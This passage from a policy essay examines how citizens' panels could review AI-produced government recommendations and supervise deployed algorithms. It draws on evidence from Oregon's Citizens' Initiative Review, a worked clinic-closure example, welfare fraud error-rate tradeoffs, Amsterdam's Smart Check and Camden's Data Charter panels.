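On the Oregon labelling measure, readers got about four and a half of eight questions right, and the control group got about three. Across all five measures, after adjusting for age, education and other traits, reading a statement added 12.9 percentage points. The gap between people with a high school education or less and college graduates was 8.8 points.

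These estimates of the gains are probably a little high. Gastil and colleagues counted people as readers only if they spent a minimum time on the page. In the Oregon experiment, they gave a statement to 630 people but compared only the 309 who counted as readers with all 324 people in the control group. People who take the time to read may already know more. The Phoenix comparison is weaker still because people chose for themselves whether to read the statement. In Colorado, the state's ordinary voting guide raised knowledge about as much as the panel's page did.

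The statements also changed some votes. In Jackson County, 75% of the people who received one supported the seed measure, compared with 63% of the control group. In Colorado, readers who met the time limit became less likely to support labelling, although the panel had narrowly favoured it, so they evidently weren't just copying its verdict. But this result depends on counting only the readers who met the time limit. Without the limit, support was about 41% among people who received the guide, with or without the panel's page, and 50% in the control group. Readers in neither place changed how they weighed the values at stake.

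A panel's vote is a poor forecast of the election. Four of the seven panels that voted sided with the eventual majority. The 2010 panel on mandatory sentencing opposed the measure by 21 to 3, but it passed with 57% of the vote. In a single year, two panels considered labels on genetically modified food and split 11–9 in opposite directions. The measures and the witnesses differed, but two different panelists could have reversed either result. An 11–9 tally is best read as a sign that informed people disagree.

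The order of the arguments on the page also affected how readers judged them. Among Jackson County readers who saw the arguments in favour first, 63% rated the opposing arguments weak or very weak. Among those who saw the opposing arguments first, 61% rated them strong or very strong. The order made no significant difference to votes, but printing half the copies in each order would be a cheap precaution.

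### How many people it reached, and why it stopped

Awareness of the review among Oregon voters rose from 40% in 2010 to 54% in 2014, when 44% said they had read at least one statement. The true figures may be lower, because people who agree to answer questions about an election probably follow elections more closely than those who decline. *The Citizens' Initiative Review*, a slide presentation on the programme, gives response rates of only 9% and 4% for the telephone surveys of 2010 and 2012.

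The researchers found most of the statements' claims accurate and verifiable, though a few statements each contained one minor error. They also found that shortening the panels from five days to four in 2014 caused disruption. They wrote the evaluation for the Democracy Fund, which had also given money to Healthy Democracy, the organisation running the panels, to expand them. The National Science Foundation provided most of the research funding.

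The commission has been on hiatus since 2018, according to the Oregon Secretary of State's *State Voters' Pamphlet* (2025), a manual for people filing material for the 2026 elections. A bill in the Oregon Legislature would have abolished it, but the law remains in force. A lack of money may have caused the hiatus. The review relied on private funding, as the Scholars Strategy Network notes, yet the law bars the commission from taking money from political committees, company treasuries or unions, and from holding panels when it is short of funds. A bill in Massachusetts would have avoided this problem by paying for reviews from the state budget.

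The commission would have had nothing to review in November 2026. None of the 88 proposed initiatives qualified, and News From The States (2026) reports that this is the first time since 1966 that Oregonians will see none on their ballots. OPB's *Nearly every proposed Oregon initiative won’t make it onto the November ballot* (2026) reports that sponsors blamed a lack of time, volunteers and money. But the commission was inactive in 2022 and 2024, when there were four and five ballot measures respectively. A government that wants regular reviews of AI policy should fund them from its own budget, and a body other than the department under review should control the money.

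### Reviewing recommendations about AI

Connected by Data, the campaign behind the People's Panel on AI, has proposed something similar for international AI policy. In *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), the campaign's research director, Davies, listed five options for involving citizens around the world. One is "deliberative review", in which regional panels would meet before a global summit or comment on a scientific report, and public delegates or rapporteurs would carry their conclusions forward. The others are a global assembly, a network of local dialogues, large online platforms, and an expert group that pays existing assemblies to take up questions about AI.

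An assembly could now send such conclusions to the United Nations' Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI. Davies and Colom want the public to have a seat in both. A report carried by the Social Science Research Council names the Global Dialogue and the 2027 AI summit in Geneva as moments when governments could change course.

Suppose a panel of 20 people in each region receives the draft of a scientific report on AI risks. The members can examine the choices made around the measurements, such as which harms get their own chapter and what the writers mean by an "acceptable" risk, though they can't check whether a laboratory measured a model's abilities correctly. They might usefully point out, for example, that the draft describes a risk as manageable without naming anyone who would manage it.

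Oregon's results don't transfer directly to this setting. The Oregon panel wrote for voters who knew little about a measure, and the clearest benefit was that those voters learned facts. Summit delegates can get facts from their advisers, but they lack a record of how informed members of the public weigh the risks. The arguments and vote counts would therefore matter more to them than the key findings.

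A scientific report also has no opposing campaign, so the organisers would have to find critics themselves, including some who think the draft exaggerates the dangers and some who think it plays them down. If they invited only critics who think it exaggerates, members might mistake the report's position for the most cautious one in the debate.

Regional panels will sometimes disagree, as the Oregon and Colorado panels on food labels did. The delegates should then report each result separately, because averaging a result that favors strict limits with one that favors rapid access to AI would represent neither region. DemocracyNext has questioned the plans for a global assembly on AI and argues for local and regional engagement. Regional panels partly address this objection, but their conclusions still go to a summit that can ignore them.

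### How governments use AI to produce advice

AI can shape a policy recommendation in several ways. Rymon describes language models that summarise large amounts of material for elected representatives, help draft bills and look for legal loopholes. They can also write "micro legislation", small wording changes that alter how a law applies. Other systems look for patterns in data and recommend a decision using criteria that somebody set in advance.

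Rymon, a master's student, summarises other people's research and deals mostly with what these systems could do for a government rather than how often ministries adopt their advice. The best-documented use is still a modest one from the OECD's survey, software that condenses consultation responses. An official can also consult a chatbot without leaving any trace in the final document, so a government that wanted its AI-produced recommendations reviewed would first have to make officials declare them.

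Rymon draws on the political scientists König and Wenzelburger for a test of where automated decisions work well. The goal has to be clear and stable, with an agreed measure of success, and similar decisions have to come up often enough for the system to learn from them. Abortion law fails the test because people disagree about the goal. Predictive policing looks more suitable, but a lower crime rate has to be weighed against restrictions on civil liberties, which can't be measured in the same unit.

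Somebody therefore has to translate a contested idea such as "fair access to health care" into a number that software can use. That person decides much of the outcome, often before any politician sees a recommendation. A lay panel can contribute most at this step, as with the settings of the fraud software.

### What the panel must see

Members can't find that choice if all they receive is the finished recommendation. They need at least five things:

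- The goal, in the exact words or formula that the system used, and the name of whoever chose it.
- The data, with a plain account of who is missing from them. Records of clinic visits, for example, leave out people who gave up trying to get there.
- The instructions, including earlier versions and the answers they produced. An official who asks a chatbot ten times and keeps the most convenient answer has made a decision that the final answer conceals.
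- The alternatives that the system or the officials rejected, with their scores.
- The results of running the system again with different assumptions.

A language model needs a different kind of rerun from an optimisation program because it may have no formula to change and can give different answers to the same question. To review the health ministry's ranking of ten ways to cut waiting times, the panel's technical staff could ask the model the same question 20 times, with the options in a different order each time. If the same option came first in 18 runs, members would know that the ranking was stable, though it could still be wrong. If it came first in only six, the ministry would have adopted a ranking that depended largely on chance.

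The office should save these records while it works, because an official's later explanation cannot replace them. Rymon cites a warning by Crootof, Kaminski and Price that people who have to justify a machine's decision may rationalise it afterwards without understanding how the machine reached it.

### An invented example: closing three clinics

In a hypothetical case, a county has ten clinics and wants to save €3 million a year by closing three. Officials give a computer model the addresses of all residents and set it to keep the average journey to a clinic as short as possible. The model recommends three closures that would raise the average from 12 minutes to 15. The officials call this a modest increase, and the county asks a panel of 24 residents to review the plan.

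A member who doesn't drive asks how journey times differ between people with and without cars. The 5% of residents without cars now travel for 20 minutes on average, and under the plan they would travel for 55. The average for everyone else would rise from 11.6 minutes to 12.9. People without cars would bear about 58% of the extra travel time (5% × 35 minutes is 1.75 of the 3 minutes added to the overall average).

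The model made no mistake. In an average, 35 extra minutes for one person in 20 count the same as about 1.8 extra minutes for each of the other 19. The officials made this tradeoff part of the goal when they chose the average, perhaps without noticing.

There are only 120 ways to close three clinics out of ten, so the panel asks for a list of all of them. It also asks for a rerun that limits every resident's journey to 45 minutes by whatever transport they have. One member asks why the county has to close three clinics, so the staff add a version with two closures.

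| Plan | Average journey, all residents | With a car | Without a car | Longest journey | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 12 min | 11.6 min | 20 min | 40 min | none |
| Original plan, three closures | 15 min | 12.9 min | 55 min | 95 min | €3 million |
| 45-minute cap, three closures | 16.5 min | 15.8 min | 30 min | 45 min | €3 million |
| 45-minute cap, two closures | 14 min | 13.3 min | 28 min | 43 min | €2 million |

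The rerun doesn't settle the matter. Compared with the original plan, the capped plan with three closures adds 2.9 minutes of travel for each person with a car and saves 25 minutes for each person without one. Because there are 19 times as many people with cars, total travel time goes up. A member who considers only travel time should prefer the capped plan only if they value a minute saved for someone without a car at least 2.2 times as much as a minute for someone with one. Members can argue for that weighting because a journey of an hour and a half makes ill people miss appointments, but it is still a judgement they have to make themselves.

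After two more days, the panel publishes this statement:

> The model did what the county asked, but the county's goal did not account for how the extra travel would be shared out. Residents without cars would travel for 55 minutes on average, up from 20. (All 24 members agree.) We recommend the plan that keeps every journey to 45 minutes or less and still closes three clinics. Its average journey is a minute and a half longer than the original plan's. (17 of 24 members agree.) Five members would close only two clinics because they think a third closure does too much harm for the €1 million it saves. Two members support the original plan because it is quicker for 95% of residents, and they would pay for taxis for people without cars.

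The 71% majority would fall short of the 75–80% that DemocracyNext recommends for an assembly's own proposals. This matters less in a review, because the county can see the vote split and still has to decide. The smallest minority may even have the best idea, which would be lost if the statement left out minority views. If the county has 5,000 residents without cars, each visits a clinic twice a year, and a return taxi costs €40, paying for the taxis would cost €400,000 a year. The original plan would still save €2.6 million after that cost.

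### Deference to machine advice

The example depends on someone questioning the average. Members may not, because people often approve a machine's advice without much scrutiny (automation bias) and AI systems can be very persuasive. A figure calculated from every address in the county also looks more objective than a planner's opinion, even though a planner chose the goal.

Oregon's sentencing panel rejected a popular measure by 21 to 3, which shows that lay people can turn down the proposal in front of them. This is only mildly reassuring, because the panel had heard from advocates on both sides and everyone knew that the campaign behind the measure had an interest in the result. A computer model has no obvious interest, so assembly members may be less skeptical of its recommendations.

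The panel can limit the recommendation's influence on its judgment by working in a set order. On the first morning, before anyone mentions the recommendation, members write down what they want from a network of clinics. Somebody will probably say that people without cars should be able to reach one, which gives the group its own standard for judging the plan. Next, the moderators present several plans without revealing which one the model recommended, and members vote. If support for a plan jumps when members learn that the model recommended it, they should discuss why before voting again.

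To measure this effect, researchers could use paired panels like those suggested for the "95% accurate" figure and tell only one panel in each pair which plan the model chose.

Rerunning the model carries the same risk. Members who spotted the problem with the model's first goal may relax and accept the second answer, even though it comes from the same data. In the clinic case, the bus times might come from a timetable that the company is about to cut. Opposing witnesses should therefore have a chance to challenge the rerun as well as the original.

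### Choosing which recommendations to review

Oregon's commission usually reviewed two measures per election. A government that uses AI routinely could produce hundreds of recommendations a year. Reviewing 500 of them with separate 20-person panels that each meet for four days would require 10,000 members and 40,000 days of their time, so nearly all recommendations will have to go without a panel.

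Oregon's criteria of cost and constitutional importance are a good start, but a recommendation that costs little can still do a lot of harm. Criteria for AI recommendations should also include how badly a mistake could hurt someone and how hard it would be to reverse. Closing a clinic, for example, is harder to reverse than changing library hours. People outside government should also be able to request a review, perhaps by petition, because the people a recommendation harms may be the first to notice.

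Some recommendations should be chosen for review at random. If panels examine one in ten of the remaining recommendations, and an agency has issued 20 with a serious flaw, the chance that a panel reviews at least one of the flawed ones is about 88% (1 minus 0.9 to the power of 20), though the members still have to spot the flaw. Officials who can't predict which recommendations will be reviewed also have a reason to keep good records for all of them.

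Reviewing goals would take much less effort than reviewing recommendations one at a time. If the county's model also plans schools and fire stations by average travel time, one panel could consider whether the average is acceptable and what limit to put on the longest journeys. Staff would apply the answer in each case, as in NICE's arrangement with its Citizens Council. A panel would then review an individual recommendation only if it raised a new conflict. But members may accept "the shortest average journey" in the abstract and see the problem only when someone shows them the 55 minutes, so they should see worked cases before they approve any goal.

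The agency shouldn't decide what gets reviewed. Oregon gave that power to a commission made up mostly of former panelists, and the same arrangement would work equally well for AI policy.

### Who controls the information packet

The agency under review also holds most of the evidence. The county's officials could give the panel the 15-minute average but leave out the breakdown by car ownership, or run 20 alternatives and show only the three that make their plan look good. They may do this in good faith, believing the rest is unimportant.

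In interviews with 60 Oregon voters reading the statements, many doubted that the panelists' sources were objective, and one wanted to know what the panelists had read and where they got it. Healthy Democracy had dropped the neutral background witnesses in 2014, so panelists heard mostly from advocates. When Gastil and colleagues asked voters elsewhere about a possible review of their own, 65% in Colorado and 58% in Phoenix wanted it to include neutral and expert witnesses.

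An independent commission with technical staff who can run the model themselves should therefore assemble the packet. The agency would argue for its recommendation, as the sponsors of a ballot measure do, and the commission would appoint people to argue against it. In the clinic case, the obvious opponents are patients without cars, who are unlikely to have an organisation or a lawyer. The commission would have to look for these patients, pay them for their time and give them the same records as the panel, early enough for them to use the records.

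Oregon's ban on money from company treasuries should also apply here, so that the firm selling the model can't pay for the review. The firm may refuse to disclose its code or data, claiming they are trade secrets. The panel can do without the code if its staff can change the inputs and see how the outputs change, since that is how the members found the problem with the average. If the firm or the agency refuses to allow even this, the members should print what they asked for and who refused it at the top of their statement.

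## How an assembly could supervise a deployed AI system

A panel can finish reviewing a recommendation because the text doesn't change, but a deployed AI system keeps affecting people, and its error rate can rise even if nobody changes the software. Governments mostly deal with this by requiring an official to oversee each decision. In the welfare office, a caseworker would review each claim the fraud software flags and decide whether to investigate it.

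### Why officials struggle to oversee algorithms

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, but an agency can get around the restriction by having someone approve every result without reviewing it. Fourteen rely on officials to use their discretion. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it.

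According to Green, most research suggests that people can't reliably do any of this. Police in London who checked a facial recognition system's matches thought they were right three times as often as they were. American judges do overrule risk scores, but often to detain people the software recommended releasing. Training reduces people's tendency to defer to a machine but doesn't remove it, and explanations can make people trust wrong answers more. Some evidence is more encouraging, as staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a child-protection tool's errors. Still, there is reason to expect trouble, because agencies buy software to predict better than their staff do, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than the job they had before.

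The other problem is blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives could have been more careful, but the chief and the suppliers had put the system into use.

Green would therefore move the main check earlier. The agency would first publish a written case for using the algorithm, including evidence that officials can do the oversight it expects of them. The public or "a democratically accountable body" would then review that case, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. For cities, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Departments there have to report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the city council discusses the report in public before voting on it. For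 state and federal agencies, the model is the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts comments from anyone and justifies the final rule in light of them.

### Whether an assembly could give the approval

Neither model uses a lottery. An assembly would have more time for the question than a busy city council, and its members wouldn't be self-selected the way people who send in comments are. But voters can't remove an assembly, so it isn't accountable the way a council is. The simplest arrangement would leave the vote with the elected councillors but bar them from voting until an assembly has reported.

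The evidence against officials applies only partly to an assembly. A caseworker judges one claim at a time and can't tell whether a particular flag is a mistake. A panel would judge thousands of results together, in a table where a high error rate is obvious. But Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and lay people gave extra weight to whatever a risk score emphasised. Panel members who see a monthly chart of recovered money could easily start to think mainly about money.

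Green's warning about false security applies fully to an assembly. If residents have approved a system, the head of the agency can respond to the next scandal by saying that the public agreed to it. This shifts the blame to two dozen people who have even less control than the caseworkers. An approval should therefore name the senior official responsible for the system and list what the panel did not examine.

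The procedure proposed below extends Green's two stages to the whole life of a system. The nearest real cases, in Amsterdam and London, cover only parts of it.

### Approval before use

Assemblies and auditors need each other. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit as a comparison between how a system performs and what somebody expected of it, so auditors need a standard before they can start. An assembly can supply one and ask questions the professionals have overlooked. NIST, the American standards agency, for example, regularly tested facial recognition software but did not measure differences between demographic groups until outside researchers had exposed them.

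Green decides whether an algorithm should be used in a decision by rating how much personal judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm can largely take over decisions that need little judgement. People should make the decision themselves when it needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable. In the mixed cases, people should decide without the algorithm unless research shows that it helps them.

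Auditors can measure trustworthiness by running the welfare software on claims it has not processed before. Assembly members are better placed to assess how much judgement a task takes. Deciding whether a woman who didn't report a lodger was dishonest or confused, for example, takes far more judgement than picking out forms with a missing payslip. Members may also want to rule out some uses no matter how accurate the software is.

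The auditors should test the caseworkers along with the software. They might give 40 caseworkers the same 200 closed claims but show the software's flags to only half the caseworkers. If that half is no better than the other at finding wrong payments, the office can't claim that its staff and software work well together. Green notes that people can do better when they write down a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion. The panel could make this step a condition of approval.

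This step fails if it comes too late, because an office that has spent three years building a system will present the choice as launching it or wasting the money. Green would ideally have the public take part while an agency is still considering which uses to explore, so the panel should meet once before the office signs a contract and again before the launch. The first approval should cover only a trial with an end date, because the test data are always older than the claims the software will process.

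### Setting acceptable error rates

Suppose the office pays 100,000 claimants, and 2% of them receive money they aren't entitled to, through fraud or error. The auditors have tested the software at two settings.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly paid claimants it catches | 1,600 of 2,000 (80%) | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) |
| Correctly paid claimants it flags | 9,800 of 98,000 (10%) | 3,920 of 98,000 (4%) |
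| All claimants flagged | 11,400 | 5,120 |
| Share of flags that are right | 14% | 23% |

Compared with Setting A, Setting B would spare 5,880 people a wrongful investigation but miss 400 more wrong payments. Setting A would therefore lead to almost 15 more wrongful investigations for each extra wrong payment it catches.

Auditors can make the choice more concrete by estimating how much money each setting would cost and recover. If an investigation costs €150 in staff time, the 6,280 extra investigations under Setting A cost €942,000. If each extra case brings in €3,000, the office collects another €1.2 million. Setting A then yields a net gain of €258,000, or about €44 for each additional person it wrongly investigates. A member who thinks a wrongful investigation does more than €44 worth of harm has a reason to prefer Setting B. Many members would put the harm well above €44, given what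 an investigation can involve. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a methodology paper by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, reports that welfare investigators in the city can ask for bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit them at home.

The result depends on figures supplied by the office, and claimants often can't repay. If the office recovers only half the money, Setting A loses €342,000 and Setting B is the better choice without anyone having to assign a monetary value to distress.

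There are still reasons to choose Setting A. Some of the 400 missed cases also harm claimants, because somebody overpaid by mistake for two years ends up with a debt they may never clear. Amsterdam gave this as one of its reasons for checking applications. Other members may feel that letting cheats go is unfair to people who fill in their forms honestly, and the amount of money recovered doesn't measure that unfairness.

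Members could also ask for results between the two settings, or reduce the harm a wrong flag does. For instance, the office might first send a letter asking for the missing document and keep paying until it has found something wrong. A sensible decision would both limit wrong flags, for example to 4% of correctly paid claimants a year, and require that nobody lose a payment because of a flag alone.

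### Reading the monitoring data

After a year, the office will know how many of the people it investigated had been paid correctly. It won't know how many wrong payments it missed, because nobody checked the claims the software didn't flag. A report based only on flagged claims can therefore look excellent even when the software misses most wrong payments.

Auditors can estimate how many wrong claims the software misses by checking a random sample of unflagged claims, but the sample has to be large. Under Setting B, 94,880 claims go unflagged, and 800 of them are wrong. A sample of 1,000 would contain about eight wrong claims on average, but could easily contain as few as three or as many as 14 by chance, giving estimates from about 300 to 1,300 missed cases. A sample of 5,000 would narrow that range to roughly 560 to 1,040, but auditors would have to check more than 4,900 people who have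 done nothing wrong, over a thousand more than the software wrongly flags. The assembly's members have to decide whether a better estimate justifies those checks. They might accept a check of existing paperwork, which claimants would hardly notice, but refuse one that involved interviews.

The figures can worsen even if the software stays the same. If the share of wrong payments fell from 2% to 1%, Setting B would still catch 60% of them and wrongly flag 4% of the rest, but only 13% of its flags would be right instead of 23%. The panel should therefore see the actual counts every quarter, broken down by group, rather than a single accuracy figure.

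Fixed limits let members respond without redoing the analysis each time. For example, they could require the office to explain itself whenever the software wrongly flags more than 5% of any group. This rule can produce false alarms in small groups. If a group has 200 correctly paid people and the true rate is 4%, the yearly figure would exceed 5% by chance about 18% of the time. With 20 such groups, the office will probably have to explain several false alarms a year, and members may stop paying attention before a real problem appears. Auditors should tell members which breaches are too big to be chance, and combine several years of data for the smallest groups.

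### Reviewing incidents and complaints

Complaints are a poor measure of harm because the people an investigation hurts most may be the least likely to complain. Green points out that a right to human review after a decision puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom have neither the means nor the knowledge to use that right. Auditors should therefore also contact a random sample of people whom the office investigated without finding wrongdoing, and the panel should read anonymised accounts of what happened to them.

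Suppose that 60 people complain of repeated investigations and most of them are paid weekly. The auditors discover that the software compares monthly incomes. Someone paid every Friday is paid five times instead of four in some months, so their income appears to rise by a quarter. The office proposes to train caseworkers to spot these cases. The members can reply that the caseworkers didn't cause the problem, and that the office should correct how the software calculates income. Being able to challenge the proposed fix is the panel's best protection against the habit Green describes, of blaming the last person who handled the case.

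The panel should treat individual cases only as evidence about the system and should not hear appeals. If it did, members would have to read private files in full, and claimants who lost would have good reason to ask why two dozen strangers had decided their income. Urgent faults can't wait for the next meeting, so officials should deal with them without the panel, within limits it has set in advance.

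### Renewal or withdrawal

If an approval expires after two years, the office has to show why it should continue, whereas an approval with no end date leaves critics to make the case for cancelling it.

For this decision, auditors should compare the software with whatever would replace it. If it were switched off, wrongful investigations would continue, because caseworkers would go back to choosing claims themselves. In Amsterdam, according to Lighthouse Reports, caseworkers using the manual process wrongly investigated women more often than men. A panel that withdraws a biased system without looking at the alternative may bring back an older bias that fewer people measure.

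Withdrawing the software can also become impractical. An office that has let its experienced caseworkers go can't manage without it, whatever the panel decides, and Green notes that automating part of a job can erode people's skill at the rest of it. The panel could prevent this by requiring the office, from the start, to process a small share of claims without the software. This would preserve caseworkers' skills and give the auditors something to compare the software with.

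### Amsterdam's Smart Check and the Participation Council

Amsterdam has come closest to this procedure, with a system of the same kind. From about 2020 the city developed Smart Check (Slimme Check), which used 15 pieces of data to score applications for social assistance. It marked applications above a certain score as worth investigating, and staff made the decisions. The city wanted fewer investigations, less bias and a better success rate than its caseworkers had.

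At the end of 2021 the developers presented the system to the city's Participation Council (Participatieraad). Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) calls the Council "a citizen panel", but its members were not chosen by lottery. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), the city ordinance that set it up, the Council had up to 15 members, all clients of the welfare service or representatives of clients' organisations. The city executive appointed them for three years at a time, normally on the Council's own nomination. The members therefore resembled the people most affected by the system more than a cross-section of Amsterdam.

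The Council could advise on any part of welfare policy, whether or not the city asked. The executive had to consider this advice explicitly, but the Council could not block anything. It normally had four weeks to answer a request, and the executive ignored late advice. The Council could not take up individual cases, because claimants already had the right to complain and appeal.

In March 2022 the Council advised the city to abandon the system. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the Council's members thought it was discriminatory to treat characteristics such as age as signs of fraud, and that the use of personal data was out of proportion to the few irregularities it would uncover. They also objected that the city was using algorithms on people's data without transparency or democratic control. In response, the developers removed the variables that might discriminate, but they carried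 on to a live trial in 2023.

Lighthouse Reports analysed results at each stage and found that fairness was hard even to define. For the city's first model, four reasonable measures gave these results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
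| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. No adjustment could have made all four measures equal across the two groups. The figures imply that investigators had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data to be worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones, and when groups differ like this, narrowing one gap tends to widen another. The difference may have come partly from caseworkers' past habits, since the city trained the model on their investigations.

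The city chose to equalise the second measure, reasoning that the burden of wrongful investigation should fall evenly. That choice was defensible, and a panel should make this kind of choice with all four rows in front of it. After the city reweighted the cases in its training data, most of the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities on the second measure disappeared.

In the live trial, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Accounts of its overall performance conflict. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that it appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that it mainly increased the number of investigations, with hardly any change in the chance that one was justified, and suggests that the threshold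 was too low. A panel given only the first account would have had little reason to worry about the model's effectiveness.

The alderman responsible ended the project in November 2023 because the city couldn't be certain of preventing discrimination. Earlier that month Hans de Zwart, a researcher the city had asked for independent advice, had called for ending it for reasons much like the Council's. City councillors held a technical session on the system and confirmed the decision on 17 April 2024. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, citizen participation played a crucial role in the development phase. But by the time of the decision, the trial data and de Zwart's advice also supported ending the project, so it is impossible to tell how much the Council's advice from 20 months earlier influenced the outcome.

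Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) abolished the Council in January 2024, before the final vote. An evaluation had found that the arrangement wasn't working properly. For the next year, officials consulted clients' organisations with no ordinance governing this. The city then replaced the Council with an advisory council of six to 12 members, again appointed by the executive. Supervision of a system that runs for a decade can't depend on a body that the supervised authority can dissolve partway through.

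Rotterdam, another Dutch city, took the opposite approach with its Algoritmeadviesraad, an advisory council on algorithms that started work in 2022 and consists of academic experts. They can judge a model's design without much help, but they have no particular standing to say how many wrongful investigations are acceptable.

### Camden's panels on council data

The London borough of Camden, which later hosted the Waves trial on social care, asked residents to propose general rules rather than judge one system. Involve, the participation charity that designed the first panel, reports that 19 residents met on three Saturdays in September and October 2021 to draft a Data Charter for the council. The full council adopted it in January 2022.

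A second panel of about 20 different residents reviewed the charter in January 2023, using case studies of how the council had applied it. Camden Council's *Camden updates Data Charter* (2023) reports that the panel added a principle that information about data use should be clear and accessible, and strengthened another so that the council encourages its partners to sign up to the charter.

Camden Council's *Developing the Data Charter* describes recruiting both panels to match the borough's profile in the 2011 census, but does not mention a lottery. The panels wrote and revised principles, which the council then adopted, but they did not approve or reject any system. The principles are still useful because later reviewers can judge a system against them. Camden's experience also shows that new members can continue their predecessors' work, provided the earlier panel left a short written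 text.

The council's promise about new technology is less clear. Camden Council's *Our commitments to the Data Charter* promises a residents' panel before the council decides to introduce any technology or data use that is new to it. This is close to Green's second stage, without the veto. But in the 2023 announcement, the council promised only to communicate with residents, through a panel or less formal events called Camden Talks, and only if the change significantly alters frontline services. Residents would discuss a fraud model before the decision under the Data Charter commitments, but the 2023 announcement would allow the council to simply tell them about it at a neighbourhood meeting.

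The council said it would move from panels to Camden Talks by May 2024, with events in five neighbourhoods. These may reach more people. Publishing information alone had not worked; the case studies the council published in 2021 drew little feedback, according to Socitm's *Data charter and AI technologies*. But people can't examine error rates for four groups in an evening, and those who attend are self-selected. The Talks could be a good way to collect complaints and questions for a panel, though they are a weak replacement for one.

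### Getting past commercial secrecy

Trade secrets don't have to prevent an audit. Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in finance, health care, environmental protection and other fields, and found that all of them gave auditors some way to see confidential information, such as a right to enter a building or inspect accounts. Outside auditors of AI often have no such right. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, gives outside access only to academic researchers, so a panel's statistician might not qualify.

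The usual solution is to let auditors see the secrets under a confidentiality agreement and report the results to the members. This works for trade secrets, but members then have to trust the auditors. Green would not consider an algorithm trustworthy if its code and training data were hidden from public scrutiny. A panel could insist that everything a claimant would need to contest a flag be published, including the types of data used and the error rates, with only the code kept confidential. Dangerous details about frontier models are harder to handle because disclosing them could itself cause harm.

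Privacy law can block access even when the supplier is willing. Amsterdam readily gave Lighthouse Reports its code and documents but couldn't legally hand over applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests that the city ran on its own computers, returning only totals. A panel's auditors could work the same way. The process in Amsterdam was slow, and the city couldn't reproduce all of its own earlier results. The journalists also had to trust that the numbers were genuine, though they saw no sign of tampering. A panel could reduce the risk of tampering by having a court-appointed expert or the data protection authority watch the tests run.

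The best time to secure access to the system is before the office signs a contract, while the supplier still wants the business. The contract can require the supplier to allow tests, hand over records of changes and keep old versions of the software. If the supplier refuses, the panel can recommend buying a different system. Once the system is running, the panel's only leverage against a refusal is the threat of withdrawing the system.

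A government can also keep using a secret system after experts object to it. *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem, 2020) describes SyRI, a secret system that the Dutch government had used since 2014 to search for possible welfare fraud, despite objections from the data protection authority and the Council of State. Campaigners had to go to court to stop it. A panel therefore needs a legal right to information, and somewhere to take a complaint when an agency ignores that right.

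### Independence and turnover

Auditors who depend on the organisation they audit have a reason to please it. Raji and colleagues consider who selects and pays auditors a central part of any audit system. They also warn that organisations can use a good audit result to hide other failures. Clearview AI advertised its facial recognition software as "100% accurate" by a civil liberties group's method, but that result had no bearing on the legal disputes over how the company had collected people's faces. An office could use a panel's approval in the same way, so the panel should control how anyone summarises its findings.

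Amsterdam's executive appointed the Participation Council's members, funded it and supplied its secretary, but the Council still told the city to stop. Its replacement depends on the city even more. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), city staff explain policy questions to the members and write up their advice according to their wishes. The city has a fair reason for this, since the earlier council showed that unpaid members struggle without support. An independent secretariat would give members the same help without having the authority they supervise write up their advice.

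The 2015 ordinance does contain one safeguard worth copying. It made the executive responsible for ensuring that no client was disadvantaged in dealings with the welfare department for sitting on the Council. A claimant asked to join a panel reviewing fraud software may well fear a sudden investigation, and without such a guarantee might say little or decline to serve.

Turnover makes supervision harder because members leave while the software and its managers stay. A panel called once can approve a system but can't check a year later whether the office kept to the limits. Members who stay for many years learn the subject, but they also get to know the officials and stop resembling the public. Amsterdam allows two terms of three years. Shorter, overlapping terms would probably be enough for a standing assembly. If 24 members each serve 18 months and eight are replaced every six months, 16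 always have at least six months' experience.

New members also need to know why their predecessors set a limit. If the record says only "no more than 4%", the office may be tempted to ask each new group for 5%. It would have to argue against the original reason if the record added "because we thought 15 wrongful investigations too many for one caught case".

### Openings in existing law

The Cambridge ordinance is the easiest place to start because it already requires a public report and a public discussion before councillors vote. An assembly could meet between the report and the vote without any change to the law. Under notice-and-comment, an assembly could submit its findings as a comment. That comment would carry no more formal weight than any other, but Green notes that courts often examine whether an agency responded in its final rule to the comments it received. The procedure covers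 rules, though Green argues for extending it to algorithms.

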